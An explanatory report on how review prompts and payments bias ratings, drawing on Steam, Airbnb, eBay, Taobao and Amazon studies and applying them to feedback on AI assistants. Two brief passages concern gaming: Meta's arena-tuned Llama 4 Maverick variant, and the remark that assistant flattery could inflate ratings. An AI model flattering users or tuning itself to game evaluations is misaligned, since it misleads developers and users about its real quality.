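The factor R(1 − R) is 0.16 when 80% of reviews are positive and 0.0475 when 95% are, so the same shift in opinion moves the higher score less than a third as far. Suppose that an update makes complaints 50% more common relative to praise. The exact results are:

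| Score before | Praise per complaint | Praise per complaint after the update | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2.7 | 72.7% | 7.3 points |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | 85.7% | 4.3 points |
| 95% | 19 | 12.7 | 92.7% | 2.3 points |

A manager who investigates any five-point drop would catch the first case but miss the other two, even though players' opinions shifted by the same proportion in all three.

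On Steam, this ceiling accounts for about half of the lost movement. The rest is because the added reviews change less in bad months. Among people at 2–3 hours of play, the positive share fell from 88.1% in other months to 81.4% in each game's worst months. Among the added reviews, it fell from 97.0% to 96.1%. After correcting for the ceiling, the added reviews changed about half as much as voluntary ones, with a plausible range from about a fifth as much to just as much. The dilution theory is therefore probably right that each added review reflects bad months less, but there are many more reviews to make up for it.

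### Sensitivity and criterion

Chen and colleagues borrow signal detection theory from the study of perception and medical tests. The theory distinguishes sensitivity from criterion. For ratings, sensitivity is how well they separate a real change from ordinary variation, and the criterion is how much evidence a fixed rule needs before it reacts. Similarly, a smoke alarm can miss a fire because its sensor is poor (low sensitivity) or because someone has set it to go off only in thick smoke (a high criterion).

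A prompt affects sensitivity in two opposing ways, which Chen and colleagues combine in one formula:

sensitivity after / sensitivity before = φ × √( n′R′(1 − R′) / nR(1 − R) )

Here n is the number of reviews, the primes mark values after the launch, and φ is the strength of the response with the ceiling effect removed. Reviews that respond weakly lower φ, while extra reviews raise n′. With Steam's figures, measured relative to reviews just below the threshold, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.52 for equal numbers of reviews and 1.08 for the actual numbers. The observed ratios were 0.47 and 0.83. The second is lower than predicted because extra reviews reduce only sampling error. At the actual numbers, the study could neither detect a loss of sensitivity from the prompt nor rule out a moderate one.

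The criterion changed more clearly. Steam attaches labels such as "Very Positive" to scores, with fixed boundaries at 95%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20%. Chen and colleagues applied these boundaries to the reviews at 3–4 hours and counted how often a game dropped to a lower label. Before the launch, this happened in 42% of months with a downturn and 14% of calm months, compared with 12% and 8% afterwards. In reviews just below the playtime threshold, the label still dropped in 41% of downturn months after the launch, compared with 47% before. There were only 32 downturn months after the launch, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

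Simple rules of thumb also failed. In a reconstruction of the public score, a five-point fall flagged 34% of downturns before the prompt launched and 5% after. A looser rule, which raised a false alarm in 10% of calm months, caught 27% of downturns after the launch, compared with 38% for a rule with the same false-alarm rate before it. Some of that difference may have other causes, since early reviews were also moving less by then.

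Serious failures still showed up in the overall score after the launch. When developers publicly acknowledged a failure such as an outage or lost progress, the score fell by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 before the launch. Such failures produce complaints, and the prompt had added far more praise than complaints. The estimate rests on just 25 failures after the launch, but it suggests that a prompt obscures fading enthusiasm more than it obscures serious failures.

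### Prompts in AI assistants

Chen and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to feedback buttons on AI assistants, but they have no data from those buttons. How well it applies depends on what the rating prompt asks and which users see it.

Claude Code shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic says it records the user's rating and counts a click on "Dismiss" as a response. A dismissal is useful because it shows that someone saw the question and declined to answer, whereas a missing thumbs rating may mean that the user never noticed the buttons. Businesses can also run their own surveys inside Claude. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* explains that administrators choose which users see the questions, so they could repeat the mistake of the hotels that wrote only to happy guests.

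A "was this helpful?" box that appears at random would resemble the hotel group's experiment and should bring in more ratings from users with moderate opinions. One that appears after twenty messages would resemble Steam's prompt, because most users who found the assistant useless would have left before seeing it.

Other prompts, such as those that occasionally appear in ChatGPT and Google's AI Studio, show two answers and ask the user to choose one. ChatGPT's prompt has had at least two wordings. The forum post *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes one that begins, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." Another post, *Stupid Feature*, quotes one that tells users their choice "will help make ChatGPT better".

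Comparisons largely avoid the ceiling. If two versions are about equally good, each wins about half the time, and R(1 − R) is highest, at 0.25, when R is one half. A small difference in quality therefore moves the win rate about five times as far as it would move a 95% approval rate. Comparisons also don't require a rule for what counts as a good score, because raters judge each answer only against the other.

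The weakness of these comparisons is that users may choose carelessly. *Stupid Feature*, a user's post, complains about having to choose between answers that differed only in a capital letter or were both wrong. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post by another user, objects to long answers squeezed into narrow boxes that require scrolling. These posts show what annoys a few users, but not how common careless choices are. If half of users pick at random, a version that attentive users prefer 60% of the time will win only 55% of comparisons. The developer can still identify the better version, but needs about four times as many comparisons to be equally sure of it. Careless choices do more harm when they follow a pattern. If hurried users take whichever answer is easier to skim, the comparison will favour short answers.

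### Resetting the threshold for a release

The Steam results suggest that AI developers who use a fixed approval threshold to decide on releases need to reset it whenever the prompt asking users for ratings changes. This is an inference that nobody has tested on an assistant.

Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 voluntary ratings a week, 80% of them positive, and its developer holds back any new version that scores below 75%. The developer then adds a prompt late in conversations, which brings in 3,000 more ratings, 96% of them positive. Overall approval rises to 92%, although the assistant is no better. Then a bad update cuts approval among volunteers to 70%. If prompted users respond half as strongly, as on Steam, their approval falls to about 95% and the overall figure to 89%. The update would have failed the 75% threshold before the prompt was added, but now it passes by 14 points. It would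 also pass a rule that blocked five-point falls, because overall approval fell by only about three points.

An A/B test can mislead if one version causes more people to see the rating prompt, even though it avoids comparing scores from before and after a change of prompt. Imagine two equally good versions that each get 1,000 voluntary ratings, 80% of them positive. The old version also gets 1,000 prompted ratings, while the new one gets 3,000 because its conversations are longer. For both versions, 96% of the prompted ratings are positive. Overall approval is then 88% for the old version and 92% for the new. To see that nothing had improved, the developer would have to compare the voluntary and prompted ratings separately.

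## When paying for ratings raises them and when it lowers them

Many people ignore requests for ratings, so some companies also offer a coupon, points or cash. Several studies find that paid ratings are higher than unpaid ones, but when Airbnb paid its guests for reviews, the average rating fell. These results are compatible because a reward can change both who leaves a rating and what they say.

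### Two effects of a reward

A reward attracts people who would not otherwise have left a rating, and their opinions may be more or less favorable than average. It can also make raters kinder, since someone who has just received money may feel awkward about complaining.

Let w be the share of ratings that would not exist without the reward. Let m be the average honest opinion of people who would have rated anyway, and h the average honest opinion of the people the reward brings in. Finally, let b be the amount by which the reward lifts ratings above what people honestly think. If unpaid ratings are honest, then:

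change in average rating = w(h − m) + b

Paying for ratings brings in new raters, who can raise or lower the average. If mostly pleased customers already rate for free, the newcomers will be less pleased and the average will fall. If mostly complainers rate for free, the average will rise. Payment can also change the rating a person gives. It probably raises the rating when the reward comes from someone who wants a good one, and has almost no effect when the rater has nobody to please.

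Suppose that 40% of ratings come from newcomers, who would honestly give 4.2 stars, while the others would give 4.5. The newcomers then pull the average down by 0.12 stars. If gratitude adds 0.05 stars to every rating, the average still falls by 0.07, but if it adds 0.2, the average rises by 0.08.

You can't separate the two effects using the average rating alone, but counting complaints per hundred customers helps. Newcomers can only add to that count, so if it falls when a company starts paying, some people who would have complained must have softened their ratings or kept quiet.

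### Airbnb's $25 coupon

*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyses the largest experiment on paid reviews, which ran on Airbnb from April 2014 to May 2016. The paper covers about 655,000 listings that guests had booked but not yet reviewed. If a guest had not left a review eight or nine days after checkout, Airbnb emailed a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the email also offered a $25 coupon for leaving a review, valid for one year on a stay costing at least $75. Both groups received a reminder, so the difference between them shows the effect of the coupon rather than the reminder.

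The coupon raised the review rate from 24.17% to 37.01%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The 2022 version of the paper, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, has the figures for each star level:

| Rating | Reviews per 1,000 stays, reminder only | Reviews per 1,000 stays, with coupon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 4.2 | 6.2 | 48% |
| 2 stars | 4.5 | 7.6 | 69% |
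| 3 stars | 14.0 | 28.4 | 103% |
| 4 stars | 67.1 | 113.5 | 69% |
| 5 stars | 152.1 | 214.9 | 41% |

Three-star reviews doubled, while one-star and five-star reviews grew the least. This fits the earlier evidence that people with middling experiences are the least likely to write reviews.

About 35% of the reviews in the coupon group would not have been written without the coupon. If the coupon did not affect what the other guests wrote, these extra reviews must have averaged about 4.28 stars, 0.2 below the reviews Airbnb got without paying. Since they made up 35% of the group's reviews, that gap accounts for the whole 0.07-star fall in the average rating.

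The extra reviewers do not seem to have been harsher raters in general. Reviewers in the two groups who had used Airbnb before had given five stars about equally often in the past. Those in the coupon group had taken somewhat shorter and cheaper trips, which makes sense if $25 matters more to people on a budget. Some selection bias remained. Even among guests offered the coupon, those who had complained to Airbnb's customer service were less likely to leave a review.

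Gratitude was unlikely to inflate these ratings because Airbnb, not the host, paid for the coupon. A guest who felt thankful to Airbnb had no particular reason to rate the host generously. Airbnb does earn a fee on each booking, but undeserved praise for one listing mostly diverts bookings from other listings, and a disappointed guest may not book through Airbnb again.

### Why less biased reviews did not help

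Airbnb hoped the extra reviews would help new hosts find guests and help guests choose better. To test this, Fradkin and Holtz first followed the listings for 120 days. Only about 13% of listings in the coupon group got a review because of the coupon, so the difference in outcomes between the groups understates the effect of a review. Dividing that difference by 0.1285, the increase in the review rate, gives the effect of one extra review.

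By this estimate, an extra review brought a listing 7.1% more views and 9.1% more bookings (about a third of a booking). But the average stay got shorter, and neither total nights nor revenue rose detectably. The experiment rules out a gain of more than about 8% in nights per extra review, so a small benefit is still possible.

The result was disappointing partly because most listings soon got a review even without the coupon. By August 2016, 78.4% of the listings in the coupon group had at least one review, compared with 72.8% of the others. The median wait for a first review differed by only six days between the groups.

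Airbnb's display also hid much of the new information. At the time, it showed no star rating until a listing had three reviews, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star. If a listing's other two reviews gave four and five stars, guests saw 4.5 whether the coupon reviewer gave four stars or five. But search results showed the number of reviews as soon as a listing had one, which seems to be why the extra reviews attracted clicks regardless of their content.

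Hosts also had limited room to benefit. A flat can take only one booking a night, so extra interest helps only on nights when the flat would otherwise have been empty.

Guests did not end up with better matches either. People who later stayed at the coupon group's listings rated them 0.006 stars lower and spent 1.6% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year. Adjusting for differences between guests and trips reduces the drop in nights to about 1%. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of what Airbnb wanted. The rate of complaints to customer service did not change.

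The 2022 paper suggests as an explanation that a five-star review from the coupon group was a weaker sign of a good listing. When a listing's first review gave five stars, the next rating was 0.02 stars lower in the coupon group than in the other group. Only about 29% of the coupon group's five-star reviews would not have been written without the coupon, so if those account for the whole gap, the ratings that followed them must have been about 0.07 stars lower on average. That is two-fifths of the difference in the next rating between listings that started with five stars and those that started with four. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because it groups listings by their first rating, which Airbnb did not randomize.

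This could have happened because the coupon put some guests in a good mood and they rounded up a four-star stay. Or guests who needed $25 to post five stars may have been less impressed than those who did it for free. In either case, ratings as a whole can become more representative while each top rating becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

Some of the reasons for Airbnb's result would not apply to an AI assistant. A developer can use every click without rounding, and a model's capacity isn't limited the way a listing's is. But a developer that already has a million ratings is like a host whose next review is only days away. More ratings will change little unless they come from people or cover answers that the existing ones miss.

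### When the seller pays

In *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) tested what happens when sellers pay the buyers who rate them. They auctioned identical USB drives on eBay from two accounts with similar records. Some listings offered no rebate, and others promised $1 or $2 for "honest feedback", which was a large sum for a product that sold for less than $4 on average. They also varied the quality of service by sending some drives at once and others two weeks late.

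When the drive came quickly, every buyer who left feedback left praise, with or without a rebate. Late delivery produced more varied results:

| Rebate | Buyers | Left feedback | Positive share of feedback | Neutral or negative ratings per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 58% | 25 |
| $1 | 16 | 12 | 75% | 19 |
| $2 | 15 | 11 | 91% | 7 |

The last column suggests that newcomers were not the main cause. The rebates brought in slightly more feedback, but fewer buyers complained. Unless the difference is due to chance, some buyers who would have criticized the seller must have praised it or stayed silent instead.

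Each row has only 11 or 12 ratings, so the gap between no rebate and $2 could be due to chance. If rebates had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. An analysis of all 201 sales, with praise scored as 1, silence as 0 and anything else as −1, gives firmer support. In that analysis, a $2 rebate raised the average score by 0.31. The published version, Cabral and Li (2015), also reports that a rebate made negative feedback significantly less likely after slow shipping.

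Cabral and Li think that buyers were returning a favour. Offering a rebate did not raise bids, although buyers who were simply adding up costs and benefits would have bid more for a drive that came with one. In the first phase of the experiment, a research assistant mistakenly paid the $1 rebate before buyers left feedback, so they could have kept the money and done nothing. Even so, 48 of the 60 buyers in that phase left praise and 12 left nothing, exactly as in the next phase, when buyers had to leave feedback first. This comparison is weak evidence because both phases included sales without a rebate, and all the drives arrived quickly, so buyers had no bad service to excuse out of gratitude.

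The rebate distorted feedback more than the higher average suggests, because it hid most of the difference between good and bad service. Without a rebate, fast delivery earned 100% positive feedback and slow delivery 58%, a gap of 42 points. With a $2 rebate, the gap was 9 points. Someone using that feedback to decide whether faster shipping was worth the cost would have concluded that buyers hardly cared about speed. An AI developer that paid users for thumbs ratings could similarly underestimate how much they disliked a bad update. Flattery from the assistant might have a similar effect to payment.

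### Paying for detail

Paying for ratings does not always inflate them. In March 2012 Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, began letting sellers offer buyers a small rebate for feedback. The seller deposits the money with Taobao, and an algorithm decides which buyers receive it based on the length of their comments and whether they cover the product's main features, but not on whether they are favourable. In one listing, the reward was half a yuan, about eight US cents at the time.

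In *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016) studied about seven million purchases from 12,857 Taobao sellers. When a seller offered a rebate for feedback, the feedback became more detailed but not more positive. Better sellers were more likely to offer the rebate, and an item's sales were nearly 30% higher when it carried the offer.

These results fit an old theory about advertising, in which only the maker of a good product can afford to draw attention to it. Suppose that a rebate costs a seller half a yuan per review, that a good review adds two yuan to future profit, and that a bad one subtracts four. A seller whose buyers are happy 95% of the time gains an average of 1.2 yuan per review, while one whose buyers are happy 60% of the time loses 0.9 yuan. Buyers who understand this can treat the rebate offer itself as a sign of quality, before reading any reviews.

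Part of the 30% figure could come from other things sellers did at the same time. Li and colleagues compared the same item with and without the offer, which removes fixed differences between sellers. But sellers chose when to make the offer, and a seller might have done so in the same week it improved its photos. At least the rebates were too small compared with prices to work as an ordinary discount.

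The difference from eBay probably comes from the size of the reward and from who decides whether the buyer gets it. Eight cents is too little to seem like a gift, and a Taobao buyer who writes a detailed complaint knows that the seller can't withhold the money. Li and colleagues note that, despite Taobao's rules, some sellers put a card in the parcel offering money only for positive feedback.

The signal also depends on sellers being free not to pay. If every AI company paid for feedback, users could not infer from the payment which assistant was better. And because thumbs ratings are private, a company with a poor model has less to fear from inviting criticism than a Taobao seller does.

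### When a platform's rewards raise ratings

Taobao is one exception to the rule Airbnb's experiment suggests, that rewards from a platform lower ratings and rewards from a seller raise them. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* (Khern-am-nuai, Kannan and Ghasemkhani, 2018) reports another. A review platform suddenly began paying for reviews, and the study compared the change there with reviews on Amazon over the same period. The paid reviews were significantly more positive and lower in quality. Existing reviewers contributed less than before, although the quality of their reviews did not fall.

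Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms*, identify the platform as Best Buy, the electronics retailer, which gave reward points worth $0.50 for each review. That makes the result less surprising, because a shop that sells its own stock earns money when customers like what they read. In this respect Best Buy is closer to an eBay seller or an AI developer than to Airbnb, which doesn't own the flats on its site.

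The higher ratings may come partly, or even mainly, from which products people chose to review rather than from gratitude. Khern-am-nuai and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the reviews after the change were for highly rated products. Airbnb had offered its coupon for a review of one particular stay, whereas someone collecting points can choose what to review. If people review the popular headphones they love instead of the cable they have forgotten, the average rises even when every review is honest, and h is greater than m in the formula. The same could happen if an AI company rewarded users for each rating but let them pick which answers to rate.

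### What money does to effort

Burtch and colleagues also tested how money affects the care people take, in an experiment with a children's clothing shop on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. They randomly assigned 2,000 recent customers to five groups of about 400. The first group received no message, and 16 of its members wrote a review. The second got a text message asking for a review and wrote 27. Adding a 10-yuan coupon, about $1.50, raised the number to 73 in the third group. The fourth group got no coupon but read that 3,786 other buyers had written reviews the month before, and 41 of them wrote one. The fifth group got both the coupon and this information and wrote 70 reviews.

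The coupon did not make reviews longer than a plain request did. Mentioning the other buyers made reviews nearly 50% longer, with or without the coupon. Burtch and colleagues suggest that hearing about other buyers lets people see their review as a contribution to a common effort, even when they are paid. Mentioning other buyers may also attract more public-spirited people.

In a second experiment, designed to distinguish between these explanations, about 1,200 online workers were asked to comment on a survey they had taken, and some were offered four cents. Some workers were told about both the money and the other respondents, then reminded of one or the other after they agreed to comment. Those reminded of the money wrote somewhat less than those reminded of the other respondents. This suggests that thinking about payment reduces effort, but the difference was only borderline significant.

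Neither experiment found that payment made the text more positive, but the samples may have been too small to show a difference. In a much larger set of about 91,000 Amazon reviews, ratings were 0.031 stars higher and reviews were 6% shorter when the seller had given a discount. This comparison holds the reviewer and the product constant, so it comes close to measuring b alone. The 0.03-star effect of gratitude is less than half the size of the drop that newcomers caused on Airbnb.

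The effort in giving a thumbs-up or voting between two answers goes into reading the answers and checking whether they are right. The developer can't see whether a paid rater did this work, because the rating is a click either way, with no text that could get shorter if the rater skipped it.

### Paid annotators

Contractors who rank answers for AI developers are the most obvious example of people paid to rate AI. During training, a developer needs to know which answers are better so that it can make the model produce more of them. It gains nothing from a high score itself. The contractors are therefore in a different position from an eBay buyer who gets a rebate from the seller, even though the developer both pays them and owns the model.

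Ranking also leaves little room for gratitude toward the developer. A contractor who compares two answers from the same model can't rank one higher without ranking the other lower, so any goodwill cancels out.

The developer does gain from a high score when contractors compare its model with a competitor's, or when it plans to publish the results. Contractors might then rate its model higher because it pays them. Hiding the models' names and shuffling the order of the answers makes this harder, because contractors can't easily tell which answer came from their employer's model.

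Contractors may still have reasons to misreport what they think. A contractor who wants more work may choose the answer the guidelines seem to favour, and one who is paid a fixed sum per task gains by working quickly. Either incentive can distort a ranking, whether or not the contractor likes the developer.

### Free access in return for votes

Public arenas reward their voters with free use of AI models. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and combines the votes into a public ranking.

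The arena's free access should do little to bias votes toward any one company, because visitors get the same access whichever answer they choose and don't know whose model they are voting for. It is more likely to affect who votes, by attracting people who enjoy testing models or don't want to pay for a subscription. The arena's operator needs a ranking that people trust and has no obvious reason to want one model to beat another, though its neutrality would be less certain if developers were also its paying customers.

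Developers, however, gain a great deal from a high rank, which works as free advertising. They can't reward the voters, but they can tune the model to please them. In April 2025 Meta publicized the second-place arena score of an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one for download. When the arena later tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd. The arena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized to please human voters.

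The two versions may have differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole 30-place gap to tuning for the arena's voters. The case still shows that honest votes from people with no stake in the result can mislead. The voters probably preferred the experimental model's answers, but it would be a mistake to assume that the ranking applied to the model Meta released, or that it measured anything beyond what they liked.

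### Cash for preferences

Yupp was a site that paid users to compare AI answers, and it also let them use the models for free. According to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*, it offered 800 models and signed up 1.3 million people. Nico explains that Yupp planned to sell the resulting preference data to AI labs.

Yupp therefore gained from votes that labs would want to buy, not from a high score for any particular model. This makes it more like Airbnb than an eBay seller. The greater risk was careless voting, because users who are paid for each comparison earn the most by clicking quickly. Taobao's solution of paying only for informative comments would be hard to copy, because a vote without a comment gives an algorithm little to assess.

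Yupp closed in 2026, and its founders said it had not found a strong enough market, partly because AI models had improved so quickly. The closure is evidence about demand for this kind of data, but not much evidence about whether the paid votes were accurate.

A developer that gave its own users extra messages in return for a thumbs rating would match the eBay experiment more closely than any of these arrangements does. The users would know who was rewarding them and could guess which rating the company would prefer. If gratitude turned half of all thumbs-down into thumbs-up, two versions of the assistant with honest approval of 80% and 70% would score 90% and 85%, halving the difference between them. If the developer instead gave the same reward for choosing between two unlabelled answers, users would have no way to favour the company, although they could still click without reading.

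## Amazon's 2016 ban on incentivized reviews and its aftermath

For several years Amazon let sellers give products away in return for reviews, as long as the reviewers disclosed the gift. On 3 October 2016 it banned the practice and began deleting the old reviews. Economists could then compare products before and after the deletions. AI developers face a similar choice about what to do with ratings they know are biased.

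### What Amazon banned

Sellers began sending free products to Amazon reviewers in 2010, as Pu, Kwark and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncertainty-reduction or reciprocity?*. Amazon's guidelines had always prohibited paying for reviews but allowed free or discounted products if the reviewer disclosed this, according to *Update on customer reviews*, in which Amazon announced the ban. KDnuggets' *Data Science of Reviews* (2016) describes the websites, called "review clubs", that arranged many of these deals by matching sellers with willing reviewers.

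Estimates of how common incentivized reviews were vary widely. Amazon called them "a tiny fraction" of the tens of millions of reviews on its site. ReviewMeta, a website that looks for suspicious patterns in Amazon reviews, estimated that in two years they had grown from 2% of all reviews to most of the new ones, according to MarketingProfs' *What Amazon's Ban of Incentivized Reviews Means for Marketers*. In the 2022 version of their paper, Park, Aziz and Lee found disclaimers in only 0.3% of 2.4 million reviews from the weeks before the ban. ReviewMeta's sample probably overrepresented products that attracted incentivized reviews. Even if such reviews were a tiny share of the whole site, they could make up much of a single product's reviews.

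After the ban, reviewers could accept free products only through Vine, a programme Amazon launched in 2007. Amazon, not the seller, chooses Vine's reviewers. It says it doesn't reward high ratings or try to influence what members write, and it limits how many Vine reviews each product shows. The ban did not apply to books, because publishers have long sent out advance copies. An email to sellers, published in Marketplace Pulse's *Incentivized Reviews Will Lead to Selling Suspension on Amazon*, also allowed discounts open to every customer and giveaways at trade shows, where a seller can't check who writes a review.

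Amazon took about two years to clear out the old incentivized reviews. TechSpot reported that nearly two months after the ban, ReviewMeta had checked 65 million reviews of about 32,000 products and found more than 500,000 missing, 71% of them incentivized. The missing reviews averaged 4.75 stars. BGR reported that the average for all reviews fell by about a tenth of a star when the ban began. Deleting fewer than 1% of reviews would lower the average by less than a hundredth of a star, so the drop presumably reflects newly written reviews. In the sample that Park, Shin and Xie followed, 35% of the disclosed incentivized reviews were still online in March 2017, and none were left by December 2018.

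### How much higher the paid ratings were

In September 2016, just before the ban, Park, Shin and Xie collected all the reviews of 5,273 products that each had at least one disclosed incentivized review from one of Amazon's 1,000 top-ranked reviewers. They found 241,831 disclosed incentivized reviews by searching for phrases such as "received this for free". They compared these with 310,580 reviews tagged "verified purchase", which means that the reviewer bought the product on Amazon.

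The incentivized reviews averaged 4.73 stars and the verified ones 4.08. Only 0.5% of the incentivized reviews gave one star, compared with 11% of the verified ones. But sellers might simply have given away better products, so the economists estimated an equation of this form:

rating = the product's usual level + α × (1 if incentivized, 0 if not) + adjustments

Incentivized reviews were an estimated half a star higher (α = 0.48) than verified reviews of the same product, after adjusting for the reviewer's rank and number of reviews, and for the review's date and place in the product's sequence of reviews.

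Reviewers who accept free products might also be more generous raters in general. Nearly all the reviewers in the main sample appeared in it only once, so Park, Shin and Xie turned to 620 top-ranked reviewers who had written both kinds of review. They rated products 0.17 stars higher when they wrote a disclaimer. The discount study by Burtch and colleagues had found an even smaller gap.

| What the comparison holds constant | Extra stars in incentivized reviews |
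|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 |
| The product | 0.48 |
| The reviewer | 0.17 |
| Both (Burtch and colleagues) | 0.03 |

The samples differ, so subtracting one row from another won't give an exact breakdown. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the inflation came from whom sellers recruited and what those people reviewed, and less from payment changing their opinions. In interviews, active reviewers told Park, Shin and Xie that sellers approached people whose earlier paid reviews had been positive and informative. Reviewers who wanted more free products therefore had a reason to stay positive, even though no seller openly demanded five stars.

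None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. Some "verified" reviewers may have hidden a reward, which would make the true gap larger. On the other hand, someone who got a blender for free may sincerely think it good value, but that opinion is a poor guide for a shopper who has to pay full price.

The inflation was worst where it could do the most harm. For 105 appliances and electronic products, Park, Shin and Xie had quality scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products independently. They estimated that:

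inflation = 0.49 − 0.37 × quality percentile

The percentile runs from 0 for the worst product in its category to 1 for the best. Incentivized reviewers therefore added about 0.49 stars to the worst product, 0.30 to a middling one and 0.12 to the best. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect like the one on Steam.

Park, Shin and Xie suggest two psychological reasons why the disclaimer didn't restrain reviewers. After disclosing the gift, reviewers may feel free to rate generously. They may also exaggerate because they expect readers to discount what they write. Neither explanation can be tested with the review data.

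### Shoppers who saw the disclaimers

Inflated ratings would do little damage if shoppers saw the disclaimers and adjusted for them. Park, Shin and Xie tested this using Amazon's slow deletion of incentivized reviews. They collected the reviews again in March 2017 to see which products had lost disclosed incentivized reviews. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how sales of those products had changed since before the ban with how sales had changed for products that had lost none.

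Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the researchers used its sales ranking, in which a higher number means weaker sales. The rank number of products that lost reviews rose by 9.1% relative to the other group, for example from 1,000 to 1,091. A rank shows only a product's position among others, so this doesn't mean that sales fell by 9%. But if shoppers had fully discounted the labelled reviews, the inflated ratings in them should not have helped sales.

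Deletion also left products with fewer reviews, which can deter shoppers regardless of the ratings. To separate the two effects, Park, Shin and Xie split the affected products by how far their average rating had fallen. The rank number rose by about 8% for products with small drops and about 12% for those with large drops. This suggests that shoppers had responded to the inflated ratings, although products whose averages fell further probably lost more reviews too.

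After the deletions, the number of one-star verified reviews fell by about 4%, and it still fell when the economists adjusted for the products' weaker sales. They conclude that the labelled reviews had led some people to buy products that disappointed them. However, a few of the one-star reviewers may have been protesting against the paid praise rather than reporting a bad purchase.

The main weakness of this design is that Amazon chose which reviews to delete first, and products with many incentivized reviews were more likely to lose some. The two groups' sales had moved in parallel before October 2016, which is reassuring. However, the ban also stopped sellers from getting new incentivized reviews, so those who had relied on them most would have lost that help even if Amazon had deleted nothing. If giveaways counted as sales, ending them would also have hurt these sellers' rankings.

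A second test did not depend on which reviews Amazon deleted first. Amazon's British site did not adopt the ban until 22 November 2016, so for seven weeks a product could be under the ban in the United States but not in Britain. In this comparison, American sales rank numbers rose by about 26% relative to British ones, and one-star reviews fell by about 7%. The sales estimate points in the same direction as the first test, but it is imprecise, with a plausible range from 5% to 51%, and anything else that affected only American sales in those weeks would distort it.

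Shoppers may have overlooked the disclaimers, adjusted for them too little, or even taken them as a sign of honesty. Others may have looked only at the product's overall rating, which counted the stars from these reviews but didn't show the disclaimers in their text.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by recording which ratings were prompted or rewarded and then training on all ratings alike. Unlike most shoppers, an algorithm can correct every labelled rating, but the correction has to match the bias. Suppose Amazon had subtracted 0.30 stars, the inflation for a middling product, from every incentivized rating. By the formula above, those ratings would have been 0.18 stars too high for the worst products and 0.18 stars too low for the best.

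### Vine's free products

Park, Shin and Xie expected less inflation when the marketplace, rather than the seller, gave out the products. They compared Vine reviews with verified reviews of the same 432 appliances and electronic products. Vine ratings were 0.035 stars lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to rule out inflation of more than about 0.03 stars. Vine reviewers were no kinder to poor products than to good ones.

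This comparison is limited because different people wrote the two kinds of review. Vine members are experienced reviewers picked by Amazon, and if they are stricter than ordinary buyers, their strictness could hide some of the effect of gratitude on their ratings. *Text Performance on the Vine Stage?*, a study of Amazon reviews up to August 2015, compared both kinds of review written by the same people. It found that 40% of their Vine reviews gave five stars, compared with 53% of their other reviews. The published shares imply averages of 4.08 and 4.23 stars. A lower Vine average is unsurprising, since people presumably choose what they buy more carefully than what they try for free, but it gives no sign that free products made reviewers more generous.

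Apart from who arranges it, Vine also differs from a seller's giveaway because Amazon chooses the reviewers, sellers don't know who they are, and members don't lose their place for giving low ratings. The evidence can't show which of these features matters most, but it fits with the Airbnb experiment, in which a coupon from the platform slightly lowered the average rating.

The lesson for model feedback is that paying raters need not inflate their ratings if whoever chooses and pays them has no stake in a high score. An AI developer has such a stake, so copying Vine may not be enough.

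Vine may also improve what reviewers write. *Text Performance on the Vine Stage?* compared reviews while holding both the reviewer and the product constant. For a given length, Vine reviews used about 8% more words for specific product features. Their sentences also followed more smoothly from one to the next, but this improvement in coherence was at most a tenth of the usual variation between reviews. An experiment with online workers also found that paid reviews were more coherent and detailed. The study suggests that people who receive a reward treat the review as a performance for an audience. It proposes that shops keep the text of incentivized reviews, label it clearly and leave out the star rating. A developer couldn't do the same with thumbs-up ratings, because they have no text to keep.

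Free products can also affect reviews of things that people buy themselves. Pu and colleagues followed 3,487 experienced Amazon reviewers from 2007 to 2009, of whom 1,673 joined Vine. They matched members with similar non-members and found that members' ratings of ordinary purchases rose by 0.093 stars relative to non-members' ratings.

The rise in Vine members' ratings could reflect gratitude to Amazon, or members could have become better shoppers. Someone who has tried six free pairs of headphones may choose the seventh more wisely. Gratitude should raise ratings for every kind of product, but ratings rose only in categories where Vine offered samples. The rise was also larger for members who received many samples than for those who received few.

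Another result of the study supports the idea that members became better shoppers. When Pu and colleagues measured each rating against the product's average rating, the rise shrank to 0.013 stars. Most of the original increase seems to come from members buying products that other people liked too. Pu and colleagues emphasize that a small rise remained, so better choices may not be the whole explanation. Members also did not join Vine at random, and they may have picked samples in categories they were already learning about.

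### Organic reviews after the ban

Paid reviews can also affect people who never received anything from a seller. Park, Aziz and Lee, later joined by Joy Wu, studied how the ban changed organic reviews. They trained a language model to recognize disclaimers, removed the reviews that had them, and compared products that had previously received incentivized reviews with those that had not.

In the latest version of the paper, which covers 15.3 million reviews, Park, Wu and colleagues find that the ban raised the weekly number of organic reviews by 5% and their length by 9%. Earlier versions reported different effects:

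| Organic reviews after the ban | 2022 version | February 2024 version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | More | More | 5% more |
| Helpful votes | More | More | More |
| Length | Shorter | Longer | 9% longer |
| Images | Fewer | More | More |
| Tone | More negative | More positive | No change |

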